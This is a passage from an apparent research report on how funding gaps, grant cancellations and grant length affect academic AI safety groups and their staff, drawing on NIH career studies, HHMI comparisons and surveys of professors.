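Groups can lose their money suddenly even when their university supports them. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Within months it had committed well over $100 million to work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. Ough writes that for one summer FHI staff and their neighbours travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning much more.

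The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned in November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Groups with signed awards that had not yet been paid could no longer count on the money. Any group that had already hired someone on the strength of an award had to find the salary elsewhere.

Universities could also lose money they had already received, because US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt organisation's estate try to recover some payments made in the two years before its collapse. Stanford University said in 2023 that it would return about $5.5 million in gifts from FTX and related organisations, most of it for research on pandemics. Stanford, one of the richest universities in the world, could still hire and did not need to close anything. It did not say in its announcement whether any researcher lost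 a job.

A smaller employer would have had a harder choice. Suppose a laboratory received $240,000 in June 2022 to employ a postdoc for two years, and she started at once. By the bankruptcy in November, it would have spent about $50,000. The remaining $190,000 would cover her salary for another 19 months, but a cautious university might set it aside for a possible claim. It would also have to worry about a claim for the $50,000 already spent on her salary.

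Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. This bridge funding probably saved some projects, but it also made the field more dependent on a single donor. Open Philanthropy could offer it only because its money came from a different source than FTX's.

### Federal grants cancelled since 2025

Before 2025, US agencies rarely ended a research grant early unless something had gone badly wrong. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants, many of them on diversity, education or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. The NIH cancelled many more. Technical AI safety was not a main target, but a group could still lose its grant because of the university it worked at.

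The clearest example is Harvard, where the NSF cancelled most of the university's grants in May 2025 during a dispute with the federal government. A Harvard group held one of the first awards from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF's AI safety programme, and may well have been affected. Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money for researchers who had lost grants. In September a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful, and payments began to resume. The gap lasted about four months, so whether many staff were still there when the grants came back probably depended on bridge funding.

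The interruption was much shorter at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the NSF suspended about 300 grants at the end of July 2025 and a judge ordered it to restore them on 12 August. The suspension affected the mathematician Terence Tao and the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, whose programmes cover machine learning among other subjects. Notice periods offer little security when funding ends, but a postdoc given the minimum 30 days' notice of layoff on the first day of the suspension would still have been employed when the judge ruled.

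Other researchers face a slower legal process. In an August 2025 ruling on NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that people seeking money from cancelled grants should generally go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but usually can't order an agency to continue a grant. A university that wins there may recover its costs long after the postdocs it employed on the grant have left.

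An executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, directed agencies to have political appointees review new awards, and to write terms that let the government end a grant if it no longer serves the agency's priorities or the national interest. A PI can't protect her staff by doing good work, because an agency can end a grant without finding fault with the research. If the chance of termination were 5 percent a year, a three-year grant would have about a one in seven chance of ending early. The true risk is unknown and probably varies widely between universities and subjects.

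Cuts to federal funding can also lead universities to withdraw permission to hire. Harvard and Stanford both announced hiring freezes in early 2025 because they were unsure of future income. Such freezes often allow exceptions for posts fully funded by outside grants, but the PI still has to request an exception and wait. Cuts to other groups' grants could therefore delay hiring even at an AI safety group with secure philanthropic funding.

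By the middle of 2026, the shortage of new NSF awards described earlier was probably a greater threat to most groups than the cancellation of existing grants. A university can challenge a cancellation in court, as Harvard did, but an applicant has little to challenge if the agency makes fewer awards. The applicant's group faces an ordinary funding gap, and if a postdoc loses their job as a result, counts of jobs lost to terminated grants won't include them.

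### How common are such endings?

This section covers only groups that ran into trouble, so it can't show how often groups lose their funding or close. To estimate that risk, a researcher would have to list every group that existed in a given year and track what happened to each, including those that did nothing newsworthy. The list would include CHAI, whose main funder renewed its five-year grant, as well as FHI.

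The closures of the two Oxford institutes are also only partly independent cases, because both institutes worked at the same university, dealt with the same faculty and relied heavily on the same funder. If one of these was the main cause of both closures, the two cases count as one piece of evidence about that cause. The institutes were also unusual because most AI safety groups belong to computer science departments, where their methods and publications are familiar.

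A search for closures would miss many failures, too. FHI was famous, and its end was explained in a final report, a book chapter and hundreds of online comments. When an ordinary laboratory loses its only safety grant, the professor keeps her post, the postdoc leaves and the website may not change for years. The group has effectively closed, but there is no public record of it. Public cases could therefore make closure seem either more or less common than it is.

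## What career data show about funding gaps and departures from universities

An ordinary laboratory that loses its only grant may leave no public account of the loss, but its staff still appear in payroll and tax records. Economists have used such records to follow people who worked in American biomedical laboratories. No comparable data exist for AI safety groups, whose staff can more easily find well-paid work in companies, so the biomedical results need some adjustment before they apply to these groups.

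### What a late renewal does to laboratory staff

Tham and colleagues found that over a fifth of renewed R01 grants had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and they also traced what happened to the staff. They used university payment records to identify who worked in each laboratory, then linked those people to US tax records, the 2020 census and publication data. They compared staff who went through such a gap with staff whose laboratories got their money sooner. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the comparison, so the study measures only the harm from delayed funding. The harm from losing funding altogether is probably greater.

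The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, the share of staff without a US job rises from 6 to 14 percent in the laboratories with a gap, and from 5 to 10 percent in the others. These are increases of eight and five percentage points, so the estimated effect of the gap is three points. Subtracting the five points matters because many postdocs and students leave around the end of a grant anyway.

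This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without a funding gap. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and it could be wrong here because the NIH doesn't delay grants at random. If it renews its favourite projects first, the delayed laboratories may include more that were already struggling, and some of their staff would have left anyway. Leaving out grants that the NIH never renewed makes the two groups more alike, but some difference may remain.

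Some funding delays have little to do with a laboratory's quality. Congress usually passes the federal budget late, and parts of the NIH respond by holding back money. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) reports that in fiscal 1996, when the government shut down twice, more than 40 percent of renewals at the National Cancer Institute had a gap, compared with just over 10 percent at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Because a laboratory's risk of a gap depended a good deal on which institute funded it, comparisons between laboratories with and without gaps are more credible.

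| Staff affected by a gap of more than 30 days | Change in the chance of not working in the US |
|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | Up 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent |
| Postdocs and graduate students in those laboratories | Up 6.1 points |
| Faculty | No clear effect |
| Staff in laboratories with several R01s | No clear effect |

If three points is a 40 percent increase, about 7.5 percent of staff in laboratories with one R01 would have had no US job even without a funding gap. A late renewal therefore left about three more in every 100 without a US job.

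Tax records don't show jobs abroad, so these three could be unemployed, caring for children or working in another country. Tham and colleagues used the census to separate people who stayed in the US from those who left. About half of the additional group seem to have left for good, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year, so few of them seem to have continued their research in a foreign laboratory. Departures rose most among postdocs and graduate students.

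Staff who kept working in the US earned 20 percent less than colleagues with continuous funding, and earnings fell most for trainees and other non-faculty staff. Tham and colleagues found no lasting shift into industry jobs, though many people in AI safety would expect one.

Funding delays account for about 5 percent of US non-employment in the data. The share is modest partly because most staff never go through a funding gap in a laboratory that depends on one grant. For those who do, the effect is substantial. Tham and colleagues estimated in a 2024 presentation that it was about a third as large as the effect of motherhood on non-employment among people with doctorates in biology. One of the six PIs they interviewed said they had "lost some really good people".

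A funding gap of 30 to 90 days raised non-employment by 4.5 percentage points, while a longer gap raised it by 1.1 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for longer gaps may be smaller because PIs who expect a long delay start looking for other money sooner, or because universities save their bridge funding for the worst cases. It is also less precise because there are fewer long gaps to study. The results suggest that a group can lose people within the first three months of a gap. If so, bridge funding that takes a committee three months to approve would come too late.

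### What happens to the group

Tham's 2023 study used spending records from 31 universities to examine laboratories. A laboratory with one R01 grant typically had four people on the payroll, including the principal investigator. Many AI safety groups are about this size.

| | One R01 | Several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals studied | 356, of which 72 had a gap | 693, of which 165 had a gap |
| Median number of paid staff | 4 | 8 |
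| Median monthly spending | $17,100 | $40,200 |
| Median monthly spending on pay | $13,900 | $30,900 |
| Spending during a gap | 96 percent lower in the worst month, 52 percent lower over 16 months | Roughly stable |
| Staff on the PI's NIH grants in the month after expiry | 87 percent fewer | 22 percent fewer |

These figures compare laboratories that had a funding gap with those that didn't. Their spending starts to differ about three months before the old grant expires, probably because PIs who already know they have won a renewal start spending it early. Spending in the laboratories with a gap catches up about nine months after expiry.

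Most staff who stop drawing pay from a grant probably still have a job for a while, which would explain why non-employment rose by only three points despite the fall of 87 percent. Their university may pay them from its own budget, which doesn't appear in the spending records, or they may move to another PI or to teaching. A year after the grant expired, though, postdocs and similar researchers in the affected laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff. These numbers are more relevant than the rise in non-employment to a PI worried about losing her team, since a postdoc who finds a good job elsewhere is still a loss to the group.

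A university administrator told Tham why postdocs suffer most. The university was more willing to cover essential costs, such as feeding live animals, than salaries, and might advise a PI in difficulty to shrink her laboratory. Graduate students could find another supervisor or teach, but postdocs would have to find a new job. Similarly, a university might keep paying for an AI safety group's computing while letting go of the researcher who uses it. This explanation comes from one administrator, but it is consistent with the career data.

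Tham found no measurable effect of funding gaps on publications, but the estimates are imprecise. A gap may also do damage that takes years to show, because scientists can write up old results while they wait and papers appear long after the work behind them. A funder that judges grantees by their papers could therefore conclude that a late renewal did no harm, even if it had led the group to lose a postdoc.

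Laboratories with several R01 grants kept up their spending when one expired, but even they had 22 percent fewer staff on their NIH grants the following month. Each of their other grants came from a separately reviewed application, which protects a group better than having several grants from one philanthropy.

### American laboratories since 2025

The cancellations and freezes that began in 2025 were larger and less predictable than the delays in either study. STAT, a health and science news outlet, surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH grantees (Wosen, 2026, *National survey of NIH-funded researchers shows precarious state of U.S. science*). STAT reported that more than a quarter had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled research. One scientist took a 95 percent pay cut to try to avoid laying anyone off.

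According to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026), 35 percent of the researchers whose funding had been cut or delayed had all their money back by the end of 2025, 26 percent had some of it back, and 27 percent had none. The survey therefore covers both funding gaps and permanent losses, whereas Tham and colleagues studied only gaps. It also has no comparison group, and the PIs who were hit hardest had more reason to reply.

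In the same survey, 13 percent of researchers said their laboratories had lost someone to another country because of funding changes (Ostertag 2026, *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers*). This is a share of laboratories, each of which might have lost one person or several, so it can't be compared with the three points in the earlier study. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* describes a separate Boston Globe survey of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts. A third had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. Both shares are somewhat higher than the national ones, perhaps because the federal government froze so much of Harvard's money.

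Joan Brugge's breast cancer laboratory at Harvard had a seven-year, $7 million NIH grant, longer than either of CHAI's main grants. The government froze it in April 2025 and restored it in September. By then, Brugge had lost seven of her 18 staff, according to WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026). Some had lost their own federal fellowships, and she had told others that she couldn't guarantee their salaries.

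During the freeze, Harvard researchers also couldn't apply for their next grants. A judge lifted that ban, but Brugge had already missed the deadline, so her funding was due to run out in August 2026. She lost nearly two-fifths of her staff because of the five-month gap. She raised enough private money to restore two posts for at least a year, but they were harder to fill because applicants were wary.

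Young scientists seem to have changed their career expectations in response to such cases. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs soon after the changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the US fell by 21 points. People don't always act on such intentions, and the survey came at an alarming moment. The concern extended beyond biomedicine. In a nationally representative survey by SciOPS, a project at Arizona State University, 81 percent of academic scientists said students or postdocs in their laboratories had become more worried about their job prospects.

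Azoulay and colleagues describe a 2025 federal policy of paying out multi-year grants in full at the start instead of year by year. This should protect the winners from later cuts, but it also uses up the budget faster. At the National Cancer Institute, success rates fell from about one in ten applications to one in 25. ITIF's *US brain drain threatens scientific and biopharmaceutical leadership* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimates that the NIH awarded 24 percent fewer R01s in 2025, or 1,319 fewer than expected.

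Much of this drawback is temporary. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on five-year grants of $200,000 a year, so that it supports 500 grants at a time and starts 100 each year. If it begins paying new grants in full upfront, it still owes $80 million that year to the 400 older ones, and the remaining $20 million covers only 20 new grants. The number then rises by 20 a year and returns to 100 in the fifth year. Over the first four years, the agency starts 200 fewer grants than it would have, and many of the rejected applicants will be PIs seeking renewals. A philanthropy that pays one year at a time, as Schmidt Sciences does for large projects, would face the same problem if it switched. One with a fast-growing budget could avoid most of it.

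For now, more PIs are competing for fewer awards. Scientific American reports that NIH applications rose by 12.9 percent in 2025, while success rates fell by 29.6 percent. Tham and colleagues studied late renewals, but the typical problem today may be that grants are not renewed at all.

### Where AI safety staff could go

A postdoc in AI safety who loses her salary has more alternatives than most biologists. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, 70.7 percent of people who completed AI doctorates in the US and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, and 20 percent stayed in academia. In 2011 each share was about 41 percent. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) puts industry's share at about a fifth in 2004. It also reports that companies' hiring of AI professors had increased eightfold since 2006.

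These figures show that companies hire many people with AI doctorates, but they cover all of AI, not just safety. The most recent graduates included finished four years ago, before much of the growth in company safety teams. The figures also describe people choosing a first job after a doctorate, who may never have wanted to stay at a university. The number of postdocs who leave AI safety groups because a grant ends could therefore be much smaller or larger than the figures suggest.

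A funding gap might therefore lead an AI safety researcher to join a company rather than become unemployed, and a study like that of Tham and colleagues could then miss the damage. Suppose ten postdocs each earn $75,000 and their grant is renewed late. Two leave for companies that pay them $300,000 each, and eight stay. Tax records would show no unemployment and a rise in average earnings from $75,000 to $120,000, although the group had lost a fifth of its postdocs. A study of AI safety would need to record where people work and whether they still publish, as well as their employment and pay.

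Whether AI safety loses anything when researchers leave a university depends on what they do next. If they join a company's safety team, they may continue much the same research with better models and more computing power. The university still loses their teaching and their independence from the companies they study, and perhaps some of the work that a company wouldn't let them publish. If they move to product development, the field loses them altogether. A funding gap that would end a biologist's career may do little harm to an AI researcher's, but harm the group she leaves just as much.

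Some people in AI safety groups have no job offer from a company. Administrators and researchers who work on the theory of agents, for example, may struggle to find work outside a university. The biomedical results are a better guide for them. A foreign postdoc with 60 days to find a new sponsor may take the first suitable job, and large companies often hire faster than universities.

NIH R01 grants can be renewed for decades, and PIs usually apply for renewal one to two years before the money runs out. But many AI safety funding calls are one-off, so a group whose grant ends may have no renewal to wait for, and its staff have less reason than biologists to stay through a gap.

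### Why people leave

A researcher who moves from a university to an AI company usually gets better pay, more computing power, access to unreleased models and a contract with no end date, all at once. Counting such moves therefore can't show which of these mattered. Funders need to know because longer grants address only the insecure contracts.

CHAI's research scientist post pays at most $156,000, while leading AI companies have advertised safety research posts with base salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. Guaranteeing the lower salary for five years would not persuade someone who mainly wants the higher one to stay. The gap in computing power is even larger. Ahmed and colleagues calculated that in 2021 industry's AI models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. A researcher who wants to study how the biggest models behave has a reason to leave even if her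 university job is permanent.

Company jobs may also be less secure than they look. American employers can generally dismiss staff at short notice, and an open-ended contract doesn't guarantee that the research will continue. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. But a researcher who loses a job at one AI company can probably find another, and she will have saved more than she would have at a university.

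Professors offer a partial test of whether funding gaps drive departures, because their own jobs don't end with a grant. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) documented many AI professors, some of them tenured, moving from North American universities to companies between 2004 and 2018. The same has happened in AI safety. Anca Dragan of CHAI went to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Sam Bowman, who ran an alignment research group at New York University, went to Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Fear of losing their own salaries is unlikely to explain these moves, although a PI may well tire of raising money to pay the rest of the group.

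The former FHI staff who have said why they left blamed the faculty or the institute's own management, not low pay or short contracts. But they were senior or well established, and they left by choice. A postdoc whose contract expires has no resignation to explain, so public accounts probably understate how often people leave because their funding ends.

Larger studies of AI researchers haven't separated these reasons either. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to study moves from universities to industry. Researchers who worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, were more likely to move, and so were those whose papers had more citations. This is consistent with companies competing for the researchers they most want, but those researchers could have moved for pay or for computing power. The records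 also don't show how much time researchers had left on their contracts.

The best evidence against job insecurity as the main reason people leave comes from *The Declining Interest in an Academic Career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017), which followed 854 doctoral students in science and engineering at 39 American universities. About 80 percent were interested in an academic career at the start, and a quarter of all the students later lost interest. Their expectations about academic jobs and research funding did not explain the change. Some had come to want different things from a job. But these students had not yet lived on one- or two-year contracts, and a postdoc with children may feel differently. *Scientific American* cites a 2023 OECD report on young scientists in insecure, badly paid posts, and says that they often leave research, particularly if they are women or have children.

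Tham and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of insecurity. A late renewal changes when a laboratory gets its money, but not what companies pay or what equipment they own, so better pay elsewhere can't be the whole reason people leave after a gap. But the study doesn't test job security alone, because the laboratories also cut their purchases by as much as 93 percent, and some people might have left because they could no longer do their experiments. The size of the effect must also depend on the alternatives, and the same gap could push far more people out of a university if companies pay three times as much.

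A choice experiment could separate the reasons more directly. Researchers would choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, contract length, computing power and access to models. If they were equally happy with a two-year post at $150,000 and a five-year post at $130,000, the longer contract would be worth $20,000 a year to them. *Job Choice in Academia* (Janger and Nowotny, 2016) used this method to compare university posts with different salaries, career prospects and research funding. No such study of AI safety researchers seems to exist, though one would cost little compared with the grants it could inform.

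### The Future of Life Institute's donation condition

The Future of Life Institute has tried to keep its fellows out of AI companies by making the move less profitable. According to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, fellows agree to donate half their gross pay each month if, within two years of completing the fellowship, they take a job at a company that is racing to build AI of human level or beyond and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. The donation includes half of any bonuses and stock options and goes to a charity acceptable to both sides. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the condition applies even to jobs on their safety teams. The institute asks its doctoral fellows to agree to the same terms.

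Under the condition, a fellow who moves to a company at $320,000 would keep $160,000 before tax after donating half her pay. That is twice the fellowship's $80,000 stipend but only slightly more than the top of CHAI's range for research scientists. The condition removes most of the financial advantage over a senior university post, but a fellow without such a post would still double her income. It does not affect the computing power or access to models that a company offers. The wording sets no end date for the donations, and the two-year limit applies only to when the job starts, so a fellow who joins a company after 18 months could in principle owe half her pay for as long as she stays.

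The institute gives two reasons: it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and it considers such moves "a net negative for humanity". The first reason doesn't depend on the second. A postdoc who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has an incentive to go easy on its models when she tests them, and the condition weakens that incentive by halving the reward. Donors may also object to paying to train people whom wealthy companies then hire, but if a fellow does leave, at least some of the money goes to charity.

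The second reason is much more controversial. Many people in AI safety think that company safety teams do essential work because they can test and change a model before its release. If they are right, the condition discourages people from taking some of the most useful jobs in the field. It may also deter good researchers from applying for the fellowship, especially those who aren't sure where they want to work. A determined fellow could get around the condition by spending two years at a non-profit or a company that it doesn't cover. Stock options in a private company are often hard to give away, so that part of the promise could be difficult to keep.

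The condition also doesn't make university jobs last longer. The postdoctoral fellowship must be renewed each year, so the fellow accepts limits on her next job with no guarantee that she will keep her current one. If the institute declined to renew her funding, she might need a new salary within weeks, and the companies on the list would be the most likely to offer her one. It isn't clear whether a fellowship that ends this way counts as completed.

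The institute lists only four postdoctoral fellows since 2022, too few to show whether the condition changes where fellows go next. Comparing them with other postdocs wouldn't help much, because someone who accepts such terms was probably less interested in joining a company in the first place. The institute could use its current review of the fellowships to exempt fellows whose funding ends early. This would address the objection about involuntary departures and still discourage people from using a charity's money as a route to a job at an AI company.

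## What comparisons and surveys show about longer grants and research choices

Short grants may also affect researchers who never leave, if they choose quick or safe projects to secure the next grant. A clean test would require giving similar researchers the same yearly budget for different lengths of time and tracking what they studied, which would be very expensive. Economists have instead compared funders with different rules, compared two kinds of funding within one country, and asked professors what they would do with hypothetical grants.

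### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, funds biomedical scientists who run laboratories at their own universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH funding. HHMI's rules came close to the incentives recommended in Manso's model, described earlier, which combine tolerance of early failure, rewards for later success and prompt feedback.

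| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 holder |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Usually 5 years, but 3 or 7 for some | Typically 3 to 5 years |
| What the money is for | The scientist's research in general | A specific project with planned results |
| Renewal | A lenient first review, based on five papers and a short plan | A full application, often with extensive early results |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other money | No such phase-out |
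| Feedback | A defence before an elite panel, and yearly meetings with other investigators | A written critique of the application, of variable quality |

The sample included 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, who worked in the same fields. These prizes were too small to support a laboratory for long, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

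HHMI chooses people with excellent records, so a simple comparison could not separate the effect of its money from its skill at choosing. The economists therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from sex, degree, career age, type of laboratory, previous NIH funding and number of highly cited papers as senior author. They then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated chance. In one version of the method, a prize winner with chance *p* of appointment has a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 20 percent chance gives a weight of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance gives a weight of 3. As a check, the economists also compared each scientist's work before and after appointment.

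In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, after adjusting for each paper's age.

The economists interpret these failures as a sign of riskier work, but someone who publishes more papers will usually have more failures too. Dividing each figure by the growth in total output suggests that an HHMI paper was about 40 percent more likely to reach the top 1 percent (1.96 / 1.39) and no more likely to fail (1.35 / 1.39). This calculation is rough because the percentages come from separate estimates.

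The evidence on research topics better supports the idea that HHMI investigators took more risks. Their papers had newer subject keywords than the comparison group's, their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work. NIH reviewers also gave their grant applications worse scores, perhaps because the reviewers disliked unusual ideas or because the investigators put less effort into applications they didn't badly need.

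### Why the comparison can't isolate duration

HHMI gave its investigators more time, money and freedom, and better feedback, all at once. The appointment also brought prestige, which may have attracted citations and good students regardless of what the scientist worked on. The 73 investigators trained 83 later winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. Some of that difference is probably because the best students wanted to work with HHMI investigators.

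The difference in grant length was also smaller than the study's reputation suggests. About 70 percent of the HHMI investigators had first terms of five years, 15 percent had seven and 15 percent had three, an average of five. A typical R01 lasted three to five years. Comparing the three-year investigators with the seven-year ones wouldn't isolate the effect of term length, because HHMI set terms by academic rank and the comparison would mostly be between junior and senior scientists.

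The two-year phase-out may have mattered more than the length of the term. With it, a five-year appointment guaranteed seven years of funding, and an investigator whose main project failed could look for new money without closing her laboratory. Her postdocs and technicians also had two years' warning. An AI safety funder could copy this rule without lengthening its grants, though it would have to set aside money for the phase-out.

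Freedom to change direction may matter more than a longer grant. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third because they thought it would fail. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong results within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. His grant was of ordinary length, but he used it as if it had no restrictions. He said that failure would have ended his NIH funding, and scientists who took similar risks and failed are much less likely to have told their stories.

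Nintil, a research blog, calls the HHMI result "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a programme for a narrow elite would work as well if expanded. HHMI scientists already had the track records, equipment and staff to use their freedom well. A new AI safety group with one postdoc might benefit less from the same terms. It might also benefit more, because it has fewer other ways to survive a failure.

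### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Researchers at a national university in Japan can have both secure and competitive funding. The university gives each professor's unit some block funding, a standard research allowance that doesn't depend on past results. In the early 2000s, this was very roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year. Professors can also compete for project grants.

In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) asked Japanese professors how they had paid for the research behind a particular paper published between 2001 and 2006. The main sample has 1,399 papers. The researchers classed a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution. About three-quarters of the projects met this threshold.

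They measured novelty by which journals a paper cited together. If chance alone would produce 1,000 pairings of two journals in a year's papers and only 100 occur, the pair has a commonness of 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. A paper scores as novel if the rarer pairs in its reference list have very low commonness. This measure detects unusual combinations of existing knowledge but misses other kinds of originality, and an unusual combination may be useless.

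| Professors | Novelty of competitively funded papers relative to block-funded ones |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35 higher |
| Associate and full professors | 0.60 higher |
| Assistant professors | 0.34 lower |
| Men | 0.40 higher |
| Women | 0.55 lower |

Competitive funding was associated with more novel research on average, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had expected, but with less novel research among assistant professors and women. These differences are modest relative to the scores' standard deviation of about 2.1. The estimate for women is also fragile, because women led only about 5 percent of the projects, or roughly 70 papers, and the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding.

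Reviewers may reject unusual proposals from people without a reputation, or junior researchers may become more cautious after they win a grant. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues compared projects that had gone to plan with projects that had changed course. The disadvantage for junior researchers appeared in both groups and was larger in projects that had changed. This suggests that both explanations are partly right, though the researchers admit that the test rests on "perhaps heroic" assumptions.

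The study compares two types of funding but doesn't measure how long either lasts. It is still relevant to job security, because Japanese assistant professors generally had permanent employment until reforms that began around 2000. Many of those in the sample therefore probably didn't risk their jobs by proposing unconventional work, yet they still seem to have done more conventional work when they had to compete for money. For an AI safety group, this is an argument for giving junior researchers a small budget they don't have to compete for, perhaps from a gift, as well as a longer contract.

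### What professors would do with a longer grant

Because the grants in their survey were hypothetical, Myers and Tham could vary both length and size at random and so separate the effects of time and money. They e-mailed 131,672 professors at about 150 large American universities between October 2022 and March 2023 and analysed answers from 4,175. Only about 3 percent completed the survey, but the respondents closely resembled other professors in their publications and grants, and a statistical correction for who replied made little difference.

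In the first experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million that lasted two to ten years. They could spend it on any research but couldn't extend it. They then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes it would allow them to make.

| Change to research | Share who chose it | Estimated effect of doubling the grant's length |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | Up 1.2 percentage points |
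| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | Up 0.8 points |
| Work faster | 36% | Down 3.9 points |
| Pursue new directions | 33% | Up 0.6 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | Up 1.2 points |

The estimates in the last column come from the study's regressions, which use the logarithm of grant length, so moving from two years to four has the same estimated effect as moving from four to eight. Only the fall in speed is statistically clear. It applied to professors with and without tenure, so some of the haste in research seems to come from the grant's end date.

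The average effect on risk combines opposite responses from tenured and untenured professors. In one of the study's models, doubling the grant length raises the share of tenured professors who choose riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowers the share of untenured ones by nearly 4. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that long grants make untenured professors timid, because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, and a professor who came to value one more had to give up another. But there is no sign that extra time made them bolder. Those still awaiting a tenure decision expected it in about two and a half years on average, and someone who may lose her job in year three has little use for money that is still available in year seven.

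These effects are small. In 2015 part of the NIH introduced the MIRA grant, which offered about 30 percent more time for 10 to 20 percent less money. Myers and Tham calculate that a change of this kind would change the share of professors choosing any given strategy by at most about one percentage point. A single grant doesn't change how universities promote people or how journals choose papers, and most professors expect to win other grants.

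Professors offered larger grants were also more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to try new directions. A tenfold increase in money reduced the share choosing new directions by about 4 percentage points. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need scarce inputs, such as the right postdoc, which money can't buy quickly. Recent AI safety calls offer far more money per year than the median US grant, so they may encourage groups to expand their existing work.

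### The price of another year

The second experiment measured how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. Each professor saw a grant of two to five years with a stated amount and a grant of six to ten years with the amount left blank. They filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant offered about $782,000 over three and a half years, and professors considered about $607,000 over eight years equally attractive.

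Myers and Tham describe these preferences with a formula in which *A* is the total amount, *D* is the number of years, *γ* is the weight on money and *α* is a constant for each researcher:

value = *α* × *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*)

They estimate *γ* at about 0.8. To find the four-year grant that is worth as much as $900,000 over three years, set the two values equal. The constant cancels, which leaves:

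*A*^0.8 × 4^0.2 = 900,000^0.8 × 3^0.2

*A* = 900,000 × (3/4)^(0.2/0.8) = 900,000 × 0.931 ≈ $838,000

The professor would give up about $62,000 for the fourth year. Across the whole sample, the figure was about $50,000 a year, with estimates from $34,000 to $57,000 depending on how the economists treated extreme answers. The table applies the same calculation to longer grants and shows how many postdocs each grant could fund if a postdoc cost $120,000 a year and the group had no other expenses.

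| Length | Total of equal value to the professor | Per year | Postdocs employed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $900,000 | $300,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | $838,000 | $209,000 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | $792,000 | $158,000 | 1.3 |
| 6 years | $757,000 | $126,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | $666,000 | $67,000 | 0.6 |

A PI with these preferences would be equally happy with two and a half postdocs for three years or one postdoc for about six. A postdoc who was sure of being hired would much prefer the six-year grant, but one who might not be hired could reasonably prefer the three-year grant because it creates more jobs.

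Professors with less secure salaries would give up less money for a longer grant. Those who drew a large share of their salaries from soft money would give up about $48,000 for another year, compared with $63,000 for those who drew little. Myers and Tham had predicted this difference, because a grant dollar is worth more to a professor when it also helps pay her salary.

American funders seem to value time more highly than professors do. From the numbers of grants of each size and length that they award, Myers and Tham infer a weight on money of only about 0.4. A funder with that preference would value $900,000 over three years about the same as $585,000 over four. This inference treats hundreds of funders as one and depends on strong assumptions, so it's much less reliable than the survey. But if it is roughly right, US funders already offer longer and smaller grants than professors want.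 AI safety funders have given large, short grants, which may be closer to what PIs would choose, even if the PIs' staff would choose differently.

### Fast Grants and unrestricted money

A survey of scientists who received Fast Grants suggests much larger effects. Fast Grants was a programme based at George Mason University, launched in 2020 to fund urgent Covid-19 research. In the survey, 78 percent of recipients said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, according to *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of Fast Grants co-founder Tyler Cowen.

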